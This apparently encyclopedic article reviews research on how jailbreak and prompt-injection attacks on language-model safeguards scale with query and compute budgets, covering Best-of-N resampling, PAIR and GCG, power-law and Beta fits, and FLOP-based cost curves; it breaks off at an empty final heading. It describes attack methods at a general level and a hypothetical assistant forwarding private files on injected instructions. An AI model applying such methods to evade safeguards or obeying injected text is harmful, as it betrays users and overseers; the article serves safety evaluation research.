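# How adaptive attacks on AI safeguards scale with compute and query budgets

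## What is an adaptive attack, and what does it spend?

In an adaptive attack on an AI system, the attacker revises the attack based on the system's responses or on how its protections work. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers and now study them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. These models respond to an input, called a prompt, with text and, in the case of agents, actions such as sending an email. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and add further checks around them. An attacker who meets a refusal can repeat the request, rephrase it, or use another model to find a better prompt. Whether a protection works therefore depends on how often the attacker may try, what resources they have, and what they learn from each failure.

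### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is anything meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or obeying an intruder. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides safeguards against misuse into three kinds. System safeguards block harmful behaviour when the attacker already has access, access safeguards keep the attacker off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as new attacks appear.

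Developers usually combine several safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer who trains the model to refuse, then adds an input classifier (a separate model that reads each request and rejects harmful ones) and an output classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The developer also bans users who keep making suspicious requests, uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts, and retrains the models every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. The target of an attack is whatever the attacker faces, which may be the bare model or the full system, and a result for the bare model may not hold for the full system.

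Most attacks on language models are called either jailbreaks or prompt injections. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the system's output, for instance by overcoming its refusals. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that override those of someone the model ought to obey. The injection is direct if the attacker enters it as a user, against the instructions of whoever built the application, and indirect if the attacker puts it in material the model will read later, such as a web page or a shared document. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains an instruction to forward private files, and the assistant forwards them. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind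 SQL injection, a decades-old way of inserting commands into database queries.

The practical difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection is who gets hurt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaking as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as turning the system against its user. The measurements look much the same for both.

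### One measured attack

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will write a defamatory article about a public figure, an example from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026). That forbidden behaviour is the goal. The attack method turns the goal into an input, which the tester sends to the target model. One input and its response make one attempt. A judge, which may be a person but is usually another language model, then compares the response with the goal and decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, the tester may try again until the query budget, the number of attempts allowed for each goal, runs out. The tester normally moves on to the next goal after a success.

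A benchmark is a list of such goals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) sets out a widely used version of the procedure, in which the attack method generates inputs for every goal, the target completes them, and a classifier acting as judge decides which completions count as successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on which the judge finds a success. Judges make mistakes, so the ASR is an estimate.

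Because the number of attempts matters so much, careful authors attach it to the rate. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, give the formal version. Let sᵢ(N) be 1 if at least one of the first N attempts at goal i succeeds, and 0 otherwise. For a list of m goals,

ASR@N = [s₁(N) + s₂(N) + … + sₘ(N)] / m.

Suppose a tester makes up to ten attempts at each of 200 goals, stopping work on a goal after the first success. If 20 goals succeed on the first attempt and another 70 between the second and the tenth, ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@10 is 45%. If those 70 took five attempts each on average, the tester made 1,470 attempts in all, of which 90, or about 6%, succeeded. Two papers could therefore report 6% and 45% for the same experiment, depending on whether they count attempts or goals.

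Mazeika and colleagues set the target model to always choose its most probable next word fragment, which in principle makes it give the same response whenever it receives the same input. Deployed chatbots generally choose with some randomness, so an input that failed once may succeed when the attacker sends it again.

### Replaying, resampling and revising

The simplest attack sends every target the same list of inputs that worked on some earlier model. Nasr and colleagues say researchers commonly test defences this way, reusing published collections of jailbreak prompts. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it measures resistance only to those inputs, some of which the developer may have trained the model to refuse.

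A Best-of-N attacker instead makes up to N new attempts by a single method and succeeds if any of them works. The method might scramble the wording of a request at random, or have a language model write a hundred separate versions of it. The attempts are independent, so earlier failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success. The success rate still rises with N, at a pace that depends on how the chance of success per attempt varies across goals. Replaying a list and Best-of-N are both fixed attacks, because the target's responses affect only when the attacker stops, not how it produces the next attempt.

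An attacker who revises uses the target's responses. Ehghaghi and colleagues run a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a second language model acts as the attacker. At each step it receives the current prompt, the target's response and the judge's verdict, then writes the next prompt. Some other methods keep a population of candidate prompts and generate new ones from those that come closest to succeeding. Others use reinforcement learning to update the attacker model itself, so that what it learns from one attempt carries over to later ones. Human attackers also revise by reading the refusal, guessing what triggered it, and changing that part of the prompt.

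"Adaptive" also has an older meaning that does not involve feedback. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Someone who studies a filter's published design for a month and then gets past it with a single input has made an adaptive attack in this sense, even without learning anything from a response. Off-the-shelf PAIR, by contrast, revises its attack at every step but uses no prior knowledge of the defence.

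*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image classifiers, separates the two meanings. It calls an attack adapted if its author configured it to bypass a known defence, and self-adaptive if it adjusts its own settings to the target's behaviour while it runs. For example, one defence detects attackers by the similarity of the images they submit. An attacker could adapt by rotating or shifting the images, which might hide the similarity, and the attack self-adapts if it works out from the target's responses how much to rotate or shift them. Strong attacks tend to do both. Nasr and colleagues, for example, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, then let it search.

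Designing an attack around a defence takes mostly expert time, while revising one takes mostly queries. A statement that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without more detail. The attack might have been a generic revising program that nobody aimed at the defence's weak spot, or a clever design that was tried only once.

Comparing adaptive and fixed attacks raises a second ambiguity. If an attacker who revises a hundred times succeeds more often than one who replays a list once, the revisions, the extra tries, or both could be responsible. To separate these effects, a tester needs a budget-matched control, which is a fixed attack that starts from the same attacker and uses the same budget. The adaptation gain is the ASR of the adaptive attack minus the ASR of its control.

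### What the attacker spends

"The same budget" raises the question of which budget. At least five are in use.

| Resource | What the tester counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Responses that the target gives for each goal | Anything the attacker does away from the target |
| Attacker-model tokens | Words and word fragments that the attacker's own model reads and writes | The size of that model, and human effort |
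| FLOPs | Floating-point operations, the arithmetic that all the models perform | Bans and rate limits |
| Money | Fees, hardware, accounts, attacks bought from others | Skill, and changes in price |
| Expert hours | Time that people spend on the attack | How good those people are |

None of these can be converted exactly into another. He et al. put target queries first because every attack without inside access must make them, anyone can count them, and a provider can ration them, since repeated hostile queries may lead to rate limits, warnings and suspended accounts. Ehghaghi et al. prefer FLOPs, which put a compute-heavy optimisation program and a template that needs little compute on one scale, though outsiders can only guess at the figure for a closed commercial model. An attacker who fears a ban and one who is short of graphics processors would both be right to rank the same methods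 differently.

Counting an attacker's effort goal by goal misses some of it. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a simple, automatic way of turning any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Finding one may take weeks, but using it for each further goal then takes almost no effort. Rehearsal can also go uncounted. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model built at OpenAI that can query the defending model repeatedly while it works on a prompt injection, then submits one final version. In training, only that final version earns a reward. If a real attacker rehearsed this way on a copy of the model, the victim's logs would show a single attempt.

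### What the attacker sees and knows

How useful a query is to an attacker depends on what information it returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final output, the text of an answer or a refusal. At the next, the attacker also receives the model's scores or probabilities for each possible token. Even when the model refuses, the attacker can then tell whether a change of wording made the forbidden answer slightly more likely. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to calculate which changes to the input would push the output in the desired direction. The attacker can do this on private hardware, without a provider monitoring it.

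Some cases fall in between. A filter may return a confidence score along with its decision, and the attacker can use that score to improve the attack step by step, even if the model behind the filter returns only text. Unlike an outsider typing into a chatbot, GPT-Red often receives token probabilities, and its tool for querying the defender also returns feedback from judge models.

Knowing how a defence works is separate from having access to the system, and evaluators tend to assume that attackers know a lot. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, meaning their assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to assume by default that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security engineers call this default Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 text. A defender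 may still keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that the secret is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed hidden instruction that a user can extract from a chatbot through repeated queries would fail the second condition.

### Work factor

Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that receive the request for the defamatory article. The first complies at once, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both score 100%, even though the second took ten times as many attempts.

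Results at a single query budget can also mislead about which attack is more dangerous. He et al. tested two methods on 200 HarmBench goals against a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The methods were Best-of-N with random perturbations and TAP, in which an attacker model revises its attempts along several branches. TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% at five queries per goal but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% at a hundred.

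Older branches of security measure a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million per second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is good enough therefore depends on who is likely to attack it and what resources they have.

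Clymer and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safeguards. Members of a red team, people hired to attack the system, work through a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each has fulfilled against the hours spent. Actual bans would disrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get around a ban. The developer then compares the resulting curves with an estimate of how long would-be attackers would keep trying. In an invented example, one safeguard gives way after two hours and another after three weeks, and one would-be attacker in twenty would persist for three weeks. Given enough time, both safeguards have an ASR of 100%, but the slower one stops nineteen attackers in twenty. The success rate alone can't show this because it doesn't measure how long attackers are willing to persist.

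Researchers disagree about whether to consider an attacker's effort when judging a defence. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence holds, not how hard it is to break. They add that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not offer cryptographic security. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have finite budgets and weigh costs against returns, so making attacks more expensive could also offer protection, as lowering their success rate does. Ignoring effort seems right for judging an author's claim that a defence stops attacks. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to consider how expensive its safeguards are to break, because an expensive attack may still deter most of the people who would misuse the model.

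The password analogy is limited because we can count every four-letter password and work out the effort of trying them all, but nobody has a comparable count of the inputs that might jailbreak a language model. The easiest jailbreak may be a trick that no tester has thought of. A red team that breaks a safeguard in forty hours has shown that people of its skill need at most forty hours, and that figure falls as soon as someone publishes a quicker method. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer keep the red team working after release, searching social media and black markets for new attacks, and repeat the estimate as new attacks turn up.

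## How fast does success grow when attempts are independent?

An adaptive attack has to beat a fixed attack with the same budget, and a fixed attack also improves with repetition. Take a single goal, and suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the other attempts. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

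If each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 95% in three hundred. The chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially with the number of attempts, N. It falls to 10% after about 230 attempts and to 1% after another 230. For small p, it is close to e^(−pN), which depends only on the product of p and N. If a safeguard lowers p from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

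### Goals of unequal difficulty

A benchmark's ASR@N is the average of this formula over all its goals, and that average depends on how difficulty varies among them. Suppose two lists of goals both have an ASR@1 of 1%. On the uniform list, every goal has p = 1%. On the mixed list, a tenth of the goals have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0. A hundred attempts per goal break about 63% of the uniform list but only 10% of the mixed one, because the other 90% of its goals can't be broken with any number of attempts.

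For a given mean p, any spread in difficulty lowers ASR@N once N exceeds one, because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so the spread raises the average failure rate. ASR@1 therefore sets an upper limit on the success rate of N independent attempts, 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit the true ASR@N lies.

An attacker who will settle for any harmful answer reaches the ceiling. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, analyze the case where each attempt goes to a goal picked at random. Every attempt then has the same chance of success, the mean p, so the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts. On the mixed list, a hundred such attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time. A hundred attempts at every goal would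 break only a tenth of the goals, and this is the figure ASR@N measures, which applies to an attacker who wants one particular thing.

### Ten thousand attempts per goal

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). They sent each model up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests, with random changes to the letters and capitalization. A language model judged the responses, and people checked every one it flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 (0.6%).

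Most of the successes came early. With 100 attempts per goal, the attack succeeded on 41% of the goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) also broke OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages describe safeguards from 2024. Later researchers have taken up the shape of the curve instead.

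That shape means the goals cannot all be equally difficult. If all 159 goals had the same value of p, an ASR@100 of 41% would imply a p of about 0.5%, and a thousand attempts at each goal would have broken more than 99% of them. But the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed on 22% of the goals after ten thousand attempts.

Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves with a power law,

−log(ASR@N) = a N^(−b),

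where a and b are constants for each model and type of input. The left-hand side is zero when every goal has fallen and grows as the ASR drops. On a plot with logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line of slope −b. A line through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures, 41% at a hundred attempts and 78% at ten thousand, has b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the budget then cuts −log(ASR) by a little under half. Along that line the ASR would be about 62% at a thousand attempts, 88% at a hundred thousand and 93% at a million. Progress never stops, but each further gain costs far more than the last.

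Hughes and colleagues call the growth "power-law-like", and some of their curves depart from a power law. Success against GPT-4o grows faster than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N, which the researchers attribute to their procedure. The program stopped working on a goal as soon as the judge flagged a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the goal counted as a failure, even though a real attacker would have kept trying.

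They also tested how much of the effect comes from varying the request. After 500 attempts on GPT-4o, the varied requests had broken 56% of the goals, 22 times as many as repeating the plain request. But when the researchers resent the successful variations, they worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The success of an attempt therefore depends on both the choice of variation and the target's random choice of words. Attempts that reuse one variation share the first choice, so they are not independent. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proves that several responses to one variation never give a better chance of success than the same number of responses to fresh variations. The reason is the same one that made the mixed list harder than the uniform one. When p varies, repeated attempts at the same p are more likely to all fail than if p always equalled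 its average.

How hard a goal is to achieve seems to depend partly on the goal itself. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked the goals by how many attempts each took. The rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. The exception was a model trained with a defence called circuit breaking, whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of other models.

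### How exponentials average to a power law

Independent attempts at any one goal should drive its failure rate down exponentially, yet the average failure rate across goals falls far more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the data of Hughes and colleagues goal by goal and confirms that each goal's failure rate does fall exponentially. The slow decline in the average therefore has to come from combining goals whose failure rates fall at different speeds. The same pattern appears when language models make many attempts at mathematics problems, as described in the earlier paper that the "monkeys" in the title refer to.

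Let p be the probability that a single attempt achieves a given goal. After N independent attempts per goal, an attacker will have achieved most goals with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. Raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 attempts lowers that threshold from 1% to 0.1%. If each tenfold drop in the threshold leaves the same fraction of the remaining goals below it, the share not yet achieved approximately follows a power law in N.

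Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large N, −log(ASR@N) falls as N^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This density is flat near zero when b = 1, but when b is below 1 the goals are concentrated near zero and the attacker keeps encountering harder ones. The exponent depends only on the distribution near zero, so two benchmarks with the same ASR@1 and ASR@10 could still have different success rates at ten thousand attempts because of a few dozen nearly impossible goals.

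The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. In the data of Hughes and colleagues, success on this model grew faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, so the list had no nearly impossible goals to slow the growth of the average.

There are two conjectures about why a benchmark would have such a tail. One is that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and the other is that researchers pay more attention to results that form a striking pattern. Both imply that the exponent reflects the list of goals as much as the model. A developer who added fifty very hard goals to a benchmark would lower the exponent without changing the safeguards.

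### The Beta formula

To get an actual curve, one has to assume a distribution for p. Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is α/(α + β). Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so α plays the part of b in the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues.

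A goal with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying by the density adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), which leaves another Beta integral, so the average over goals has an exact form:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^(−α), and so

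1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts. When the attack success rate (ASR) is close to 1, this nearly matches the formula of Hughes and colleagues, because −log(ASR) and 1 − ASR are almost equal. At lower success rates, the two formulas give different curves.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values, the mean p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. Around 30% of the goals have a p below 1%, and 12% have a p below 0.1%. The table compares this mixture with a list on which every goal's p equals that mean, and with a version of the mixture in which a fifth of the goals can't be broken.

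| Attempts per goal | ASR, all goals equal | ASR, Beta mixture | ASR, Beta mixture with a fifth unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 59% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 71% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 77% |

In the plain Beta mixture, each tenfold increase in the budget eventually leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken goals standing, since 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4. To halve the number of unbroken goals, the attacker needs about 5.7 times as many attempts. A smaller α makes this much worse for the attacker: at α = 0.15, halving takes about a hundred times as many. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as rapid growth in risk, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

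They fitted the distribution to twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench goals. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching from one judge to the other lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54. Nine of the twelve fits passed their statistical checks, one was marginal and two failed. The Beta distribution described the weaker cases poorly because too many goals had success rates near 0 or 1.

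Two attacks can switch rank as the budget grows because their exponents differ. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a program trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random text changes on one attempt, but fell behind at about fifteen attempts. The fits, with HarmBench's classifier as judge, give the suffix program an ASR@1 of about 27% and an exponent α of 0.16, compared with 15% and 0.37 for the random changes. By a thousand attempts, the success rate was 93% for the random changes and 75% for the suffix program. The suffix program tended to work either almost at once or hardly ever, so repeating it added little.

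The plain Beta formula implies that attacks eventually succeed on every goal. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a fraction π of goals have p = 0, perhaps because a filter always catches them, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* likewise fits a saturating curve to success as a function of the attacker's compute. In practice, a tester can't distinguish a goal with p = 0 from one with a very small p. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.03%.

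### Power law, crossover or drifting exponent

Researchers now disagree about whether the power law continues as the budget grows. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found slow, power-law growth when they repeatedly sampled answers to plain harmful requests. When they added automatically generated adversarial text to the requests before sampling, success could grow much faster, with the share of requests not yet jailbroken falling exponentially. They call the added text a prompt injection, but use it to jailbreak the model. The attempts are still independent because the attacker doesn't revise the text between them.

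Their explanation turns on the safest contexts. A context is a prompt together with anything else that affects the chance of a safe answer, and P is the probability that one response in that context is safe. Let p̂ be the highest value that P can approach. The theorem assumes that the share of contexts with P at or above p̂(1 − ε) is about c ε^ν when ε is small, for some constants c and ν. Then, for large N,

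1 − ASR@N ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) × p̂^N × N^(−ν).

If p̂ = 1, some contexts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. The factor p̂^N then equals 1, leaving a power law. The Beta formula is the special case with ν = α. If p̂ is below 1, even the safest context has some chance of failing on each attempt, and the exponential factor p̂^N begins to dominate at roughly 1/(1 − p̂) attempts. With p̂ = 0.999, that is a thousand attempts. The factor is about 0.90 at a hundred attempts, 0.37 at a thousand and 0.00005 at ten thousand.

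According to this explanation, the curve's shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model. A weak attack raises the chance of failure in many contexts but leaves some almost perfectly safe, while a strong one leaves none. Halder and colleagues report that a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law under attack, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from it. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* covers models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and reports that the main trends are stable across attack methods and benchmarks.

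The paper also derives the two regimes from a model borrowed from the physics of spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. Possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that makes the unsafe clusters more likely. A short text acts as a weak field and gives a power law, while a long text acts as a strong field and gives exponential growth. This shows that a simple system could behave as the theorem requires, but it is weaker evidence about language models, whose answers are far more complicated than strings of binary choices.

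Biroli disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual reading of the crossover. He attacked five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires white-box access. For two of them, both Qwen models, he made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests.

In Biroli's model, each goal has a barrier of −log p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The barriers follow a normal distribution, so p is approximately log-normal. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under one judge, the fitted median p is about 1.2%. It falls to about 0.2% for a goal one standard deviation harder and about 0.04% for a goal two standard deviations harder. A log-normal distribution includes very hard goals, but its density near zero falls faster than any power of p. Such goals become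 increasingly rare, so the unbroken share declines more and more steeply as the attacker's budget grows.

The local exponent measures how steeply the unbroken share falls at a given budget. It is the slope of that share on logarithmic axes, with the sign reversed. The exponent settles at a constant under a power law but keeps rising under Biroli's model, roughly in proportion to log N. Biroli measured the exponent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier.

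| Attempts per goal | Measured, Granite judge | Measured, HarmBench judge | Biroli's model, fitted to HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A rising exponent at small budgets would be little evidence against a fixed exponent, because the exact Beta formula also starts below its final value. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the local exponent is about 0.29 at ten attempts and 0.39 at a hundred, and barely changes after that. Biroli's exponents are still rising at three thousand attempts. No single goal accounted for more than half of the unbroken share in that range, so one hard goal can't explain the rise. The evidence against a fixed exponent is strong for this model and this attack, but Biroli tested no large commercial models, so whether the same holds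 for them is unknown. A smaller test with character-level changes, the kind that Hughes and colleagues used, agreed with his model, but only on one of the Qwen models.

### A finite list of goals

His reply to Halder and colleagues concerns the length of the list. The unbroken share on a list of m goals is an average of m exponentials. Once every goal except the one with the smallest p has almost certainly been broken, the unbroken share is close to (1 − p_min)^N / m, a pure exponential. The unbroken share on any finite list of breakable goals must eventually decay this way, even if the wider population of harmful requests follows a power law or a log-normal curve. The shift to a pure exponential comes at about 1/p_min attempts.

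Biroli observed this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under the Granite judge, attacks succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts on each of the 400 goals, which puts p_min near 0.9% and the expected change near 110 attempts. Around that budget, the measured curve diverged from his predicted curve, and the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. For smaller random subsets of the 400 goals, the curves diverged after fewer attempts.

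Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with the adversarial text and not without it, on the same kinds of benchmark. This comparison doesn't rule out the length of the list as the cause, because a strong attack raises p on the hardest goals too, which brings the finite-list crossover down to budgets that a tester can reach. Both explanations therefore predict a crossover when the attack is strong. Biroli claims only that a finite list is consistent with the reported crossover. He did not test the automated attacks that Halder and colleagues used, and he says that his framework does not describe iterative attacks.

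A judge's false positives can also produce a crossover. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction of safe responses, every goal has at least that chance of an apparent success on each attempt, and Halder and colleagues' theorem predicts exponential growth in measured success. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would give a perfectly safe model an ASR@1000 of 95%. Biroli labelled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by hand and found that 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench judge flagged. On the 20 hardest goals, 2 of the 97 clear cases that only Granite had flagged were harmful. The early crossover under Granite therefore came largely from the judge's mistakes on those goals. Under the HarmBench judge, five goals had no successes in 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's model predicts a crossover at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

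### What data would decide it

The two explanations of the crossover lead to different predictions about longer lists of goals. If a strong attack gives every possible goal some minimum chance of success, adding goals will not move the crossover, because no new goal can have a p below that minimum. If the crossover comes from the hardest goal on a finite list, a longer list drawn from the same population will tend to include a harder goal, which would move the crossover to a larger budget.

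How far the crossover moves depends on the spread of difficulty. Under a power law with α = 0.4, ten times as many goals would move it by a factor of about 300. The shift is much smaller under Biroli's log-normal model. With his fitted figures for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, going from 400 goals to 4,000 would move the crossover from about 100 attempts to about 145 under the Granite judge, and from about 18,000 to about 39,000 under the HarmBench judge. Testing the HarmBench shift would take on the order of 160 million responses.

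An experiment with a smaller budget would test several thousand goals of the same kind using the prepared adversarial text of Halder and colleagues, which makes the crossover occur at smaller budgets. The tester would plot the curve for random subsets of increasing size to see whether the crossover keeps moving. People would have to check the apparent successes on the hardest goals, because a judge's false positives there would stop the crossover from moving, just as a true minimum would.

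The same data could show whether the exponent settles at a constant value or keeps changing. The tester would measure the local exponent over several tenfold increases in budget, and stop once a few goals make up most of the unbroken share. With the 159 goals that Hughes and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used, that point comes early, because only about three goals are left at an ASR of 98%. Whether the exponent changes matters most for attackers with larger budgets than any test has used. A curve fitted to the first hundred attempts and extended with a fixed exponent would understate their success if the exponent rises, and overstate it if some of the remaining goals can't be broken at all.

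## How can attacks with different costs be compared?

Each attempt in a Best-of-N attack uses about the same amount of compute, so a curve of success against attempts also shows success against compute. This doesn't hold when comparing different kinds of attack. Pasting a request into a ready-made template takes almost no compute to produce the next attempt. Refining prompts with a second language model takes compute for everything that model reads and writes. A gradient search may run the target model more than a hundred times on the attacker's own hardware to produce one new input, but a tester who counts attempts records all those runs as a single attempt.

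### Counting the arithmetic

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare these three kinds of attack by estimating the floating-point operations (FLOPs) each one needs. Their template attack, JailBroken, picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random for each attempt. Their refinement attack is PAIR, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker. Their gradient search, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adds a string of tokens to the request and changes that string step by step, using the target model's gradients to estimate which changes would make a compliant answer more likely. This requires white-box access.

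A forward pass, in which a model reads or writes text, takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. The factor of 2 arises because each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass, which calculates gradients, takes about twice as much. One step of each attack then costs:

- Templates: 2 × N_target × L_answer + 2 × N_judge × L_judge
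- Iterative refinement: the template cost + 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker
- Gradient search: the template cost + (128 + 3) × 2 × N_target × L_search

The 128 is the number of candidate changes that GCG tries at each step, each of which takes a forward pass. The 3 covers the backward pass and an allowance, half the size of the backward pass, for the search's other operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried 2 and 4 in place of 3, which changed the compute per step by at most 5%.

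For a target with 7 billion parameters, an answer of 250 tokens takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 operations, or 3.5 trillion (3.5 TFLOPs). If the request and the added string total 100 tokens, the search part of one GCG step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or about 183 TFLOPs, which is roughly fifty times as much compute as the answer.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a risk-compute curve by varying the query budget from one step to ten. For each budget, they plot the share of goals on which the attack succeeds, which they call risk, against the average FLOPs used per goal. The attack on a goal ends once it succeeds, so easy goals lower the average.

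The paper summarises each curve with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute used per goal at the smallest budget where the attack breaks at least half the goals, and it is infinite if no budget is enough. Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the total compute. This formula gives the curve's average height, a number between 0 and 1, but the paper reports the measure in risk per TFLOP, which would require dividing by compute again. Average efficiency is useful when compute to 50% risk is infinite. On one model, for example, neither GCG nor PAIR broke half the goals, but PAIR was seven times as efficient.

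Neither number measures the effort per successful jailbreak, because at 50% risk only half the goals have yielded a success, and each success has taken twice the average effort per goal. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, gives a general formula that divides average effort per goal by ASR. It then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model undefended. Suppose an attack on the undefended model averages 10 attempts per goal with a 50% ASR, or 20 attempts per success. If the defence changes those figures to 30 attempts and 10%, each success takes 300 attempts, which is fifteen times as many. Because the comparison is a ratio, it doesn't matter whether the tester counts attempts, tokens or FLOPs, as long as the unit stays the same.

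### What ten open models cost to break

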